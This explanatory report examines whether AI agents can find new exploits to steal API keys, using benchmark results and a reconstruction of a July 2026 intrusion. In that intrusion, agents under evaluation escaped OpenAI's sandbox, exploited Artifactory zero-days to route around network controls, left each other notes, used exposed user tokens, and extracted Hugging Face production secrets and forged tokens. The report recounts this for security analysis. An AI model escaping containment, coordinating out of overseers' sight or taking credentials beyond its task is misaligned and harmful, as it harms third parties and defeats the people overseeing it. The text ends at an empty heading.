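# Whether AI agents can find new exploits to steal users' API keys, and how the theft would be detected

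## API keys, exploits and the stages of a theft

An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends to a web service so that the service will grant it access and charge the right account. API stands for application programming interface, the part of a service meant for programs rather than people. An online shop, for instance, may use one outside company to take card payments and another to send text messages. Each company gives the shop a key, which the shop's software attaches to every request it sends that company. The security company CrowdStrike counts API keys among "application secrets", along with database passwords and encryption keys.

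Attackers now use AI agents to steal these keys. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a browser, and chooses its own next steps. For about a month in the autumn of 2026, attackers' agents collected keys from AI applications exposed to the internet, according to *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, a Cybernews article on an Amazon investigation. Many services leave keys where anyone who looks can find them, so these thefts don't show that an agent can steal keys through a previously unknown vulnerability.

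A copy of an API key works as well as the original because the key is only a string. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard, describes credentials of this type as bearer tokens. Any party that has one can use it without proving that it also holds a cryptographic key. Most API keys work the same way. When the issuer (the company that created the key and accepts it) receives the correct string, it can only guess whether the owner sent it from circumstances such as the network address, the hour and the kind of request.

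A thief copies the key, so the original keeps working and the owner may first learn of the theft from an unexpected bill, an exhausted quota or a warning from the issuer. The remedy is to revoke the key, which cancels it for everyone, and rotate it, which means replacing it with a new one.

### Where a web service keeps keys

Thieves often take a key from somewhere other than its owner or issuer. For example, a user who wants one web service to act for them at another gives the first service a key to the second. The first service, called the holding service, then has a copy of the key.

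An AI gateway is a program that sits between a company's applications and the firms that sell access to language models, and forwards requests and responses between them. It can store its API keys for those firms in a database, in a configuration file that it reads at startup, or in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. It can also fetch the keys from a secret manager, a separate service that stores secrets and controls who can read them.

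Keys also end up in logs, usually by accident. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, encrypts the provider keys in its database but stores request and response logs, along with cached prompts and answers, in plaintext. A key that someone pastes into a prompt can therefore be readable in a log. Operators can switch these logs off, but they then lose some of the records that would help them reconstruct a theft.

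### Keys a service can hash and keys it cannot

What a stolen database is worth depends on what the service has to do with the keys in it.

Take a key that the service issued itself. The service never has to send that key anywhere; it only has to recognise it. So it can put the key through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and practically impossible to reverse, store the result and throw the key away. The gateway described in LLM Gateway's *Hash-Only API Key Storage* works this way. It uses a keyed hash, HMAC-SHA-256, which mixes in a secret *s* that only the server has. For a key *k* the database holds the fingerprint

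*f* = HMAC(*s*, *k*).

When a program presents a string *k′*, the gateway computes HMAC(*s*, *k′*) and admits the program if the result equals *f*. A thief who copies the table gets *f* but can't use it as a key, because the gateway would hash it again and get a different value. Guessing *k* is also infeasible if the key is long and random, because 128 random bits allow about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. This system is slightly less convenient for users, who see the key only once, when they create it, and need a new one if they lose it.

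The gateway cannot store only a hash of a key *k* that a user obtained from a model provider, because it has to send the exact key to the provider with each request. It has to encrypt the key instead, storing *c* = E(*m*, *k*), where *m* is the server's encryption key, and computing *k* = D(*m*, *c*) whenever a request needs it. LiteLLM, for example, hashes the "virtual keys" it issues to its own users but encrypts the credentials it presents to others. AWS's *SEC02-BP03 Store and use secrets securely* accepts that many applications have to store secrets to work with other services, but advises customers to grant an outside party a limited role where they can, rather than hand over a key.

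Encrypted provider keys are safe only while *m* stays secret. The running service needs *m*, which is often stored in an environment variable on the same machine, so the damage depends on the kind of flaw a thief finds. If the flaw exposes only the database, the thief gets ciphertext. If it exposes only the environment variables, the thief gets *m* and any provider keys that the operator put there directly. A flaw that lets the thief run commands inside the service will normally expose both *m* and the database, which together reveal every stored provider key. The thief could then also copy the service's own keys as users send them, before the service hashes them.

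Default settings can make theft easier. MLflow, another program that stores provider keys, uses a default passphrase if the operator sets none. MLflow's *Encryption & Rotation* describes this default as acceptable only for development or a single user. If the operator of LiteLLM sets no separate encryption key, the program uses its master key instead. LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys* explains that the master key is also the administrator's key, which can be used to create new keys. A thief who obtains the master key of such an installation therefore has the administrator's powers, and with a copy of the database can also decrypt the providers' keys.

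A gateway is a more valuable target than an ordinary web service because it may hold many users' keys for several providers, and it must store them in a form that lets it recover the originals. The attackers Amazon investigated seem to have reasoned the same way. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that their agents prioritized gateways that could store credentials for multiple providers.

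Hosting platforms carry a similar risk. In May 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and small applications called Spaces, detected a breach of Spaces' authentication secrets. It revoked the compromised tokens and emailed the affected users, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets of its Spaces*. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company also added a key management service for the secrets.

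### Four routes to a key

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something the owner did not allow, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Thieves can reach a key through a known flaw, a misconfiguration, an exposed credential or a novel exploit, and only the last requires them to discover something new.

An exploit is novel, or a zero-day, if the software's maker does not yet know of the vulnerability it uses. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* reports an example from September 2026. Agents running on a system called Cairn examined MONAI Label, an open-source program for medical imaging, and in about 11 minutes found a flaw that let them write files to parts of the server that should have been closed to them. In a later session, they used the flaw to gain full control of the server. Amazon, which reconstructed the attack, classed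 the flaw as a zero-day with high confidence because it found no earlier advisory, fix or mention of it. The agents' instructions were to get control of university servers and did not involve API keys.

A known flaw is one that has been published, usually with a number in the public CVE catalogue, but that some systems have not yet fixed. Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, had such a flaw, CVE-2025-3248, in versions before 1.3.0. It lets a stranger run code on the server without logging in. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and Columbus Post includes it among the weaknesses covered by Amazon's findings from the autumn of 2026. To use it, an agent needs to find an unpatched server but does not need to discover a new flaw.

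A misconfiguration is a mistake in how the operator set up the software, and it can let a thief in even if the software works as its makers intended. Amazon's records show agents trying default administrator passwords and looking for unfinished installations.

An exposed credential is a key left where anyone can read it, so stealing it takes no exploit. The security company Sysdig investigated an attacker who got into a victim's Amazon cloud account with valid credentials from public storage folders. Digital Applied's *Secrets Management & Key Rotation* (2026) reports that GitGuardian, a company that scans for leaked secrets, counted roughly 29 million secrets that developers pushed to public pages of the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025. It also reports GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

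These routes overlap. If an owner opens a storage folder to the public by mistake, that is a misconfiguration, and a key inside the folder is an exposed credential. An attacker may also use one route to get a foothold and another to reach the keys. An AI can therefore find a zero-day and steal keys in the same incident without using the zero-day to obtain them.

### Users' keys, operators' credentials and forged tokens

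A web service has its own production credentials, which its machines use to reach databases, cloud accounts and source code. These belong to the service's operator, not its users. Losing them is serious and may lead to the loss of users' keys, because a stolen database password can give a thief access to the table where the keys are stored. But no user has lost a key until the thief reads that table. Who has to act depends on which credentials were stolen. The operator can replace its own production credentials, but users may have to go to a dozen different issuers to replace their keys.

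Attackers can forge some credentials instead of stealing them. Many services issue signed tokens. The server writes a short statement of who the bearer is, signs it with a secret signing key, and later accepts any token with a valid signature. Anyone who obtains the signing key can therefore make new tokens. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, defines forged credentials as new ones that the attacker creates, as opposed to ones stolen from legitimate users. Rotating a user's own key doesn't stop forged tokens; the operator has to replace the signing key. Forgery can also leave a distinctive trace, because the service may have a record of someone using the token but no record of issuing it.

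In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during tests. The intrusion involved users' credentials, production credentials and forged tokens, according to OpenAI and to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

### The five stages of a theft

The theft of a key from a holding service has five stages, and different parties can see each one. The table assumes that the holding service and the issuer are separate companies. "Agent's operator" means whoever runs the agent and has its transcript, which records its reasoning, its commands and the results it received.

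| Stage | What happens | Holding service | Issuer | Agent's operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The agent gets access that the service's owner did not allow | Can see it, if it logs requests in enough detail | Cannot see it | Can see it |
| Reading the key | The agent reads a database, file, environment variable or log | Can see it only if it records reads as well as changes | Cannot see it | Can see it |
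| Removing it | The key leaves the service, perhaps inside an ordinary reply | May see it in outgoing traffic, though a key is very short | Cannot see it | Can see it |
| Testing that it works | The thief sends the issuer a small request | Normally cannot see it | Can see it | Can see it, if the agent runs the test |
| Using it | The thief spends the owner's money or reads the owner's data | Normally cannot see it | Can see it | Loses sight of it once the key passes to someone else |

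When a key has been exposed in a public file, the only record of someone taking it may be a download of that file. A company that issues the keys it stores can observe both the taking of a key and its later use, provided its staff compare the records of each.

Investigators can't always reconstruct every stage of a theft. Arctic Wolf, a security company, studied attackers who used an AI penetration-testing tool called AntiFox. It found that they had searched application files and settings for database logins and other secrets, but it couldn't determine exactly how they had first broken into the web servers, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft of AWS*.

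Thieves can test a key almost immediately after taking it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented machines that, over six days, took 53 decoy keys, which are planted credentials with no legitimate use. Within ten seconds of taking each key, they tried it on the cheapest model at Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models. At that speed, the service holding the key has little chance of noticing the theft and warning anyone before the issuer receives the first request. The agents in Amazon's investigation also tested each key, then immediately put the working ones to use by adding them to a shared pool that was used to pay for the language models doing the stealing.

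An agent's operator has the fullest view of what the agent does, which helps a company testing its own agent but is little help when the operator is the thief. Amazon still got a partial view through its decoy servers, which pose as real services to record attackers. The servers received requests from agents running on ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework, and CJ Moses of Amazon writes that those requests included the agents' operating memory. This memory contained the agents' own accounts of what they had done, and Amazon could not independently verify every outcome they reported.

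### What a "yes" would require

To show that AI agents can find new exploits to steal users' API keys, a single theft must meet three conditions. The vulnerability must be unknown to the software's maker. The agent must find it rather than read about it or receive it from a person, although a person may choose the target and the goal, as the operator of the Cairn agents did. The exploit must also yield working keys that belong to users, so a table of fingerprints doesn't qualify, and neither does ciphertext without the encryption key.

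Many alarming cases don't involve both a new exploit and the theft of API keys. The Cairn agents found a new flaw, but they were trying to take control of servers. According to Amazon, the ARTEX agents took working keys, but the methods listed in the press reports relied on default passwords, unfinished installations, exposed files, known flaws and similar weaknesses.

The evidence is also spread across several sources. Checking whether a flaw was new means searching the software vendor's records and the public vulnerability catalogues, and even a thorough search shows only that nobody had reported it. The agent's transcript can show whether it found the flaw unaided. The issuer of the keys knows whether they worked, but may not know where they came from.

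## Judging from tests whether an agent can find a new exploit

Researchers measure agents' hacking ability by giving them flawed software and counting how many of the flaws they can find or exploit. The score depends heavily on what the agent knows at the start, and the most impressive scores come from tests that give it the most help. In some tests, the agent gets a description of the flaw and only needs to build an exploit. In others, it gets the source code and has to find the flaw itself. In a few, it gets little more than the address of a running web application, which is roughly where a thief outside the service would begin.

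### Exploiting a flaw the agent already knows about

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest widely used test of exploit building. It has 898 tasks based on flaws in real software. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs such as media and encryption libraries, 185 involve V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), and 193 involve the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

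For each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a compiled copy, a description of the flaw, and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch that fixed it. The agent attacks a copy of the program on a separate machine, which contains a secret string generated for the test. It can read the string only by running code with privileges it should not have. The agent succeeds if it submits the string and a second AI agent concludes from the transcript that the exploit used the intended flaw.

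With two hours and one attempt per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). The researchers ran these tests with the companies' usual safeguards switched off. When they restored OpenAI's default filters and used ordinary prompts, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. The scores therefore measure what the models can do for someone who has permission to bypass the safeguards or has found a way around them.

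Newer models score higher. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of the model for authorized security work. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4% for the OpenAI model of that name, released in September 2026. These figures are hard to compare with the original ones because the test conditions or the scoring probably differed. Machine Heart lists the ordinary GPT-5.5 at 25.95%, about twice what Wang and colleagues measured.

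Some of the tasks may be impossible, because a flaw that crashes a program can't always be turned into an exploit. OpenAI found that across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. Some model had answered each of the other 700 correctly at least once, while Astra's 42.4% is about 380 tasks. Part of the difference may come from looser scoring, since a correct answer didn't have to use the intended flaw. But much of it probably comes from the repeated attempts, and a thief can also make many attempts with several models.

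ExploitGym is a poor guide to whether an agent can steal keys from web services, even apart from the help the agent gets. None of its tasks involves a web service, and most involve memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of memory that it shouldn't. Attackers more often steal data from web applications by exploiting missing permission checks, or by entering text that the application passes to its database as a command.

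One of ExploitGym's side results does bear on discovery. GPT-5.5 captured the secret string in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it did so without using the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues read the transcripts and found that agents that took another route had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one in the description. In a few cases, the agent decided that the given flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. Some of these alternatives may have been old, published flaws that the model remembered, so the 90 cases can't all be counted as discoveries.

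Wang and colleagues also repeated the solved tasks with standard protections switched on, such as the random placement of programs in memory. The number of tasks Mythos Preview solved fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's number fell from 120 to 21.

Memory is a bigger problem in tests built entirely from published flaws, because a model may have read about the flaw or seen a working exploit during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploit building. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI built an internal test from recently disclosed flaws because models may have trained on the public ones. Astra scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from the previous three months' flaws, according to noze. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the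 whole drop.

CyberGym, an older test with 1,507 tasks, gives the agent source code and a description of a flaw, and the agent has to produce an input that triggers it. Machine Heart reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, but this doesn't measure how well it finds flaws. Scores this close to the maximum also hide differences between models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that nearly saturated tests had obscured how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

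Building exploits gets a lot of attention partly because it is easier to score than finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic first tested Mythos Preview by having it search for zero-days and write exploits for them, because no public benchmark was hard enough. The company considered this a qualitative demonstration and later used ExploitBench and ExploitGym to get precise numbers.

### Finding an unknown flaw in source code

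A thief who wants keys from a service that runs open-source software can read the code without sending the service any requests. Many AI gateways are open source, so an agent's ability to find flaws in code matters even when the thief has no inside access.

*CWE-bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can find and repair flaws without being told where or what they are. Its creators inserted flaws of 185 types into real open-source projects to make 250 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, succeeded on 67% of tasks at the first attempt and on 79% in at least one of four attempts. The creators have kept 150 of the tasks private, so no one has published fixes for them that a model could memorize.

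These scores are high, but repairing a flaw doesn't show that an agent can exploit it, because a programmer can often correct a missing check without working out how an attacker would reach it. Inserted flaws may also be easier to spot than flaws that survived years of review by the project's own developers.

These tests can also miss real discoveries because, as *SWE-Test* (2026) explains, nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a program. If the examiners count only the flaws on their list, an agent that finds a different one gets no credit.

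*MobileCybench* (2026), from Stanford University and UC Berkeley, is an attempt to solve this by testing for broken security rules instead of particular flaws. It has 495 automatic checks for 13 Android apps, and each check detects a violation no matter what caused it. The best agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had only a scrambled copy of each app. Acting as a malicious app on the victim's phone, it set off checks in 53.8% of the apps. As a remote attacker with an ordinary account, which is closer to the position of someone stealing keys from a web service, its rate was 16.7%. Across all the agents and both types of attack, access to source code raised the rate only from 28.8% to 32.8%.

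Building and running MobileCybench also uncovered 23 previously unreported flaws, most of which the apps' maintainers have confirmed. *SWE-Test* describes a 16-year-old flaw that an agent found in early 2026 in FFmpeg, a widely used media library. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line more than five million times without detecting the flaw. Together, these examples leave little doubt that agents can find flaws unknown to the software's makers, though neither example involves a web service.

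### Finding a flaw in a live web service

An agent outside a web service has to work out what the service does before it can look for mistakes. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications, which the researchers ran on their own machines. One of the applications was Dify, an AI platform that the agents Amazon investigated also targeted. Eighteen of the flaws were zero-days that the researchers had reported to the developers, 56 were published flaws, and the researchers inserted the other 36 themselves.

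In the hardest version of the test, the agent received only the application's web address. It had 150 steps and up to two hours to find as many flaws as it could, and it had to demonstrate each one. For a flaw that exposed the database, for example, it had to retrieve a random string the researchers had put there, which is much like retrieving a stored key. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 16.1% of the 110 flaws on average over three runs and 31 of them (28.2%) in at least one run.

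The agents failed mostly because they did not explore far enough. They tended to stay on the obvious pages and miss functions that appear only after a visitor has taken steps such as logging in and placing an order. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. When the researchers told the agents which addresses within the application were vulnerable, success rates rose by as much as 22 percentage points.

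Memory can inflate these results too, because an agent that recognizes an application may recall its past flaws. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) addressed this by removing or changing the names, version numbers and other identifying details of the applications in their benchmark, AnonVul, which contains 132 published flaws. Two earlier tests, CVE-Bench and BountyBench, also had tasks that hid the flaw from the agent, but they had 40 flaws each and did not disguise the applications.

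AnonVul covers business-logic flaws, in which the application carries out a normal operation for someone who should not be allowed to request it. For example, in Graylog, a program for managing logs, a user with read-only access could create an access token with the administrator's authority. Graylog's developers have fixed the flaw, but it shows how a thief might get a working credential without breaking into the server. Such a flaw is hard for an agent to recognize because the application responds just as it would to a legitimate request. To notice the flaw, the agent has to infer the rule about who may make the request, and failure to infer such rules was the most common reason agents failed in the study.

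Each agent had one attempt per flaw, with a limit of 20 minutes and $5. Claude Opus 4.8 found 19.7% of the flaws from outside and 26.5% when it could also read the source code. Yang and colleagues repeated the test for 20 of the flaws without hiding the software's identity, and the average success rate across agents rose from 21% to 41%. The agents sometimes remembered past flaws and sometimes only how the product worked. The 21% figure is therefore the better measure of discovery. But a real thief could use either kind of knowledge, so the 41% figure may be the better forecast for a service that runs well-known software.

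After breaking into a network, an agent still has to find a key. Liu and colleagues also built eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total, and gave each agent an entry point. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7% of these tasks on average. In one network, it recovered an administrator's login from a database and used it to reach another part of the network. In another, agents took over the company's internal wiki but didn't search it properly for the credentials that would have opened the code repository. They also set off decoys and triggered warnings in the logs. The UK government's AI Security Institute has a similar exercise, The Last Ones, in which an agent has to complete a simulated 32-step attack.

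### OpenAI's "Critical" designation of GPT-6 Astra

Developers also publish their own assessments of what their models can do. OpenAI rates its models' cyber capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose highest level is Critical. A model reaches that level if it can find flaws and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

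OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, one level below Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed that designation, the first of its kind, on September 1, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company based its assessment on public and private benchmarks and expert judgment. During the internal test that used recent flaws, Astra found and exploited two zero-days that nobody had planted, according to Campus Technology.

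This designation is strong evidence that Astra can find new exploits, since a company has little reason to call its own product dangerous if it isn't, though OpenAI may have some reason because the same announcement advertises the model's skill. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds the condition that the model has "the right tools and access". The designation also concerns what Astra can do across many systems, so the operator of one web service can't get a success rate from it.

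Outside researchers have found it difficult to produce an independent figure for how often Astra finds flaws in disguised web applications. When Yang and colleagues included Astra in a follow-up to their main test, OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts. That is reassuring about the public version of the model, at least against openly stated hacking tasks, but it left the researchers without that figure.

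### New web flaws found by agents, and one found by criminals

In a few cases from 2026, agents found new flaws in web software. While attempting Liu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5 found a flaw that was not on the researchers' list in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI. The flaw let an attacker write files outside the intended folder and perhaps take control of the program. The researchers checked that it was new and exploitable. The flaw that the Cairn agents found in MONAI Label, described earlier, had a similar effect. The agents that OpenAI was testing in July found new flaws in Artifactory, a web service for storing software packages.

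The most cited criminal case is weaker evidence than these. In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a zero-day exploit that criminals had prepared for a popular open-source tool for administering computers through a web browser. The exploit let them bypass two-factor authentication, the extra check many services make after a user enters a password. Google's researchers concluded that the criminals had probably built it with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI*. The researchers worked with the tool's maker to disclose the flaw before the criminals could launch their planned mass attack.

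The evidence that AI wrote the exploit comes from its code. The script had explanatory notes like those in programming tutorials and an unusually clean layout, but many human programmers write that way, and others copy code from people who do. The script also included an invented score on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of flaws. Criminals have no obvious reason to rate a secret exploit or invent a rating for it. Language models often add plausible details of this sort, so a model quite likely wrote the script.

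But none of this shows whether a person or an AI agent found the flaw. A person could have discovered it and asked a model to write the code, and the finished script might look the same. The flaw was a logic error. A developer had written an assumption about whom to trust into the program, and it contradicted the program's own login rules. Agents find flaws of this type in tests, particularly when they can read the source code, so one could plausibly have found this flaw too, but the test results are not evidence that one did.

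The exploit also required a valid username and password. An attacker who had stolen these could use it to get into a protected account. The report did not describe anyone losing API keys to it.

### From a benchmark score to one particular service

An agent that scores 20% on a benchmark may have a higher or lower than 20% chance of stealing the keys stored in a particular service. The chance may be lower because every benchmark task contains at least one flaw that the researchers know about, while the service may have none that the agent can find. Even if the agent finds one, that flaw may not expose the keys. The chance may also be higher, because benchmarks limit the agent's time and generally count only the flaws the researchers have listed.

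The next question is how many attempts the thief can make. As an invented example, say that each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a new exploit and taking keys with it. The chance that one attempt fails is then 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one success is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*,

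where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, *P* is 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

This figure is alarming, but it relies on the attempts being independent, and attempts on the same service aren't. They all face the same code. If it contains no flaw that the agent is able to find, the hundredth attempt will fail just as the first did. An average of 1% per attempt can arise in several ways, and they have very different consequences for a single service:

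| Where the 1% average comes from | Chance of success in 100 attempts on one randomly chosen service | Chance of success with one attempt on each of 100 unrelated services |
|---|---|---|
| Every service yields to 1% of attempts | 63% | 63% |
| One service in 10 has a usable flaw, and each attempt there has a 10% chance of finding it | 10% | 63% |
| One service in 100 has a usable flaw, and every attempt there finds it | 1% | 63% |

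A thief who wants anyone's keys can spread the attempts over many services and has the 63% chance in every case, but repeated attempts on one particular service may gain the thief very little.

The test results look more like the lower rows of the table than the top one. GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the web flaws in Liu and colleagues' test per run. If every flaw had been equally hard and the runs independent, three runs together would have found about 41%, but they found 28%. Opus 5.5 solved 67% of *CWE-bench* at the first attempt and 79% within four attempts, whereas the same calculation gives almost 99% for four. In both tests the agents solved some tasks repeatedly and others never.

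More time and money help only a little with the hard cases. Yang and colleagues took ten flaws that six agents had all failed to find, raised the limits to an hour and $50, and added Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 160 planned attempts, safeguards blocked 21 and eight succeeded, on only three of the flaws. Five of those successes came within the original limits, so the extra budget can't explain them. In one failed attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 testing theories about password resets and login sessions that had nothing to do with the flaw.

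Persistence can be more worthwhile than this suggests if an agent keeps notes, because it can start each attempt where the last one stopped, and its chance of success may then rise with each failure. Switching models can also help. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks, so a thief who fails to break into a service with one model may succeed with another.

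Cost is not much of an obstacle. Opus 4.8 found AnonVul flaws from outside in 19.7% of attempts, each limited to $5, so each flaw found cost at most about $25. GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym cost an estimated $34.55 on average, or roughly $260 per successful exploit, counting the failures. Both figures come from software that the researchers knew to be flawed, and a thief would also spend money on services with no flaws to find. Even so, 100 attempts at $5 cost only $500, and the agents that Amazon investigated ran on stolen keys, so someone else paid for their usage.

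Rate limits, which cap how many requests a visitor can send in a given time, should be a bigger obstacle. In Liu and colleagues' web test, an agent could take up to 150 steps per attempt, so 100 attempts on a live service could mean 15,000 steps, many of them requests that fail in suspicious ways. The service can slow that traffic or block the account that sends it. But rate limits offer much less protection if the service runs open-source software, because the thief can install a private copy, attack it as often as they like, and approach the real service only once the exploit works. The same exploit may then work on every other service that runs that version, whereas the table assumes that the targets are unrelated.

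The operator of a service that runs its own private code can give an agent the source code and a test copy, while a thief has to work from outside. This makes the agent's failed attempts useful evidence. In the middle row of the table, the operator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the service has a usable flaw, and each attempt has a 10% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If 22 independent attempts find nothing, the estimated chance of a flaw should fall to about 1%. That estimate applies only to agents no better than the one the operator used, and to the code as it was on the day of the test.

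## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion is the documented case closest to AI agents finding new exploits and using them to steal users' API keys. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym when some of the agents being tested broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems. They found new flaws and used them to extract secrets. But those secrets belonged mainly to the companies running the systems, and most of the user tokens the agents used were already public.

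Both companies have published detailed accounts of the attack. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs it from the victim's side, and OpenAI's account traces it from the company's own systems. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research also spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

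### The compromise of the package server

OpenAI ran its tests in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from a server running JFrog's Artifactory. Many agents used this server with the same login, which gave them a machine with outside connections and a place to leave each other messages.

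During training in May, agents began leaving notes. One asked for a file it couldn't find, and other agents found the notes and replied. On May 26, also during training, agents reached the internet through a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server fetch an address the attacker chooses.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym found a new flaw in how Artifactory renewed login tokens. The server didn't check a signature properly, so an agent with the ordinary shared login could become an administrator. The agents then created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. They kept this control until July 4, when the volume of their activity brought the server down.

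OpenAI found the unauthorized accounts while restoring the service. It rebuilt the server, withdrew the shared login, blocked the vulnerable feature and reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6. OpenAI had continued the tests after an alert on June 27, and it resumed them on July 7.

In the June compromise, an agent discovered and used a zero-day in a web service. OpenAI ran the server for its own research, and the agents gained administrator powers over it, not outside customers' credentials, so this isn't an example of stealing users' keys.

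### Internet access and 14 exposed tokens

The rebuilt server kept the agents off the internet for about two days. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached a public bug-tracking page. The next day, an agent took full control of the virtual machine containing its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent reached the internet by using another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to make the server relay its requests.

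The agents also looked for a machine outside OpenAI to work from. They found a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online without requiring a login, and they gained full control of the container it ran in. They did not compromise Modal's underlying platform. For storage, they used someone's account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, with a login they had found in a public archive of pasted text.

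On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. These tokens are a type of API key, and all 14 allowed the holder to make changes to the user's account. The agent confirmed that the tokens worked and posted them to the message board for the other agents.

An AI agent therefore took fourteen people's keys without needing an exploit. Agents had used tokens like these before, one on May 13 and six on May 26. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the agents used exposed credentials to access four accounts on four other services during the July attack. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

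### A dataset that made a server disclose its secrets

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that people upload. In the early hours of July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset crafted to exploit a file-disclosure flaw in that processing. A production worker, one of the programs that handle datasets, opened it, read files from its own machine, and returned their contents as if they were part of the data.

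Those files included the worker's environment variables, where Hugging Face had put credentials for its production systems. Within half an hour of the disclosure, agents had posted Hugging Face and cloud credentials on the message board. An agent later tested a pair of cloud storage credentials and reported that they were valid.

This one flaw let the agents complete the first three stages of a theft (entry, reading the key and removing it) without running any commands on Hugging Face's machines. They received the secrets in an ordinary reply to a request. If the operator had kept users' keys in the same environment variables, the agents would have received those too.

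The agents found two more flaws that day. A memory over-read made a worker return a small piece of whatever was next to the data in its memory. A template injection made a worker carry out text in a dataset's settings as instructions. An agent used the template injection to run its first command on a Hugging Face worker that afternoon, about 11 and a half hours after the first disclosure of secrets. Other agents repeated the technique, and agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

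### From one worker to several clusters

The workers ran on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. An agent used a worker to gain full control of at least one of those machines. Shortly before midnight, an agent read a credential for the tool that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a configuration error had given the account behind that credential administrator rights on several clusters. The agents listed about 54 clusters they might reach with the credential. They had administrator-level or machine-level access in more than one cluster less than 13 hours after first running code on a worker.

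Between July 11 and 13, the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They downloaded four private code repositories. In one, an agent proposed a change and used it to trigger an automated test, but the change never reached production. According to noze, Hugging Face found that its published software was intact.

By then, the agents had also obtained a Hugging Face signing key. They used it to forge a token and download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. None of that user's keys were stolen, so a search for stolen user keys would not have found the theft.

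Hugging Face had noticed the attack through its own monitoring, and it cut off the agents' network access on July 13. The last action in its reconstruction of the attack took place at 14:14 UTC. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached.

The attack had already weakened by then. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they identified. They don't know why so many stopped then. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but the episode is a poor guide to how long a defender would need to stop agents whose operator wanted them to continue.

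### How the agents got each credential

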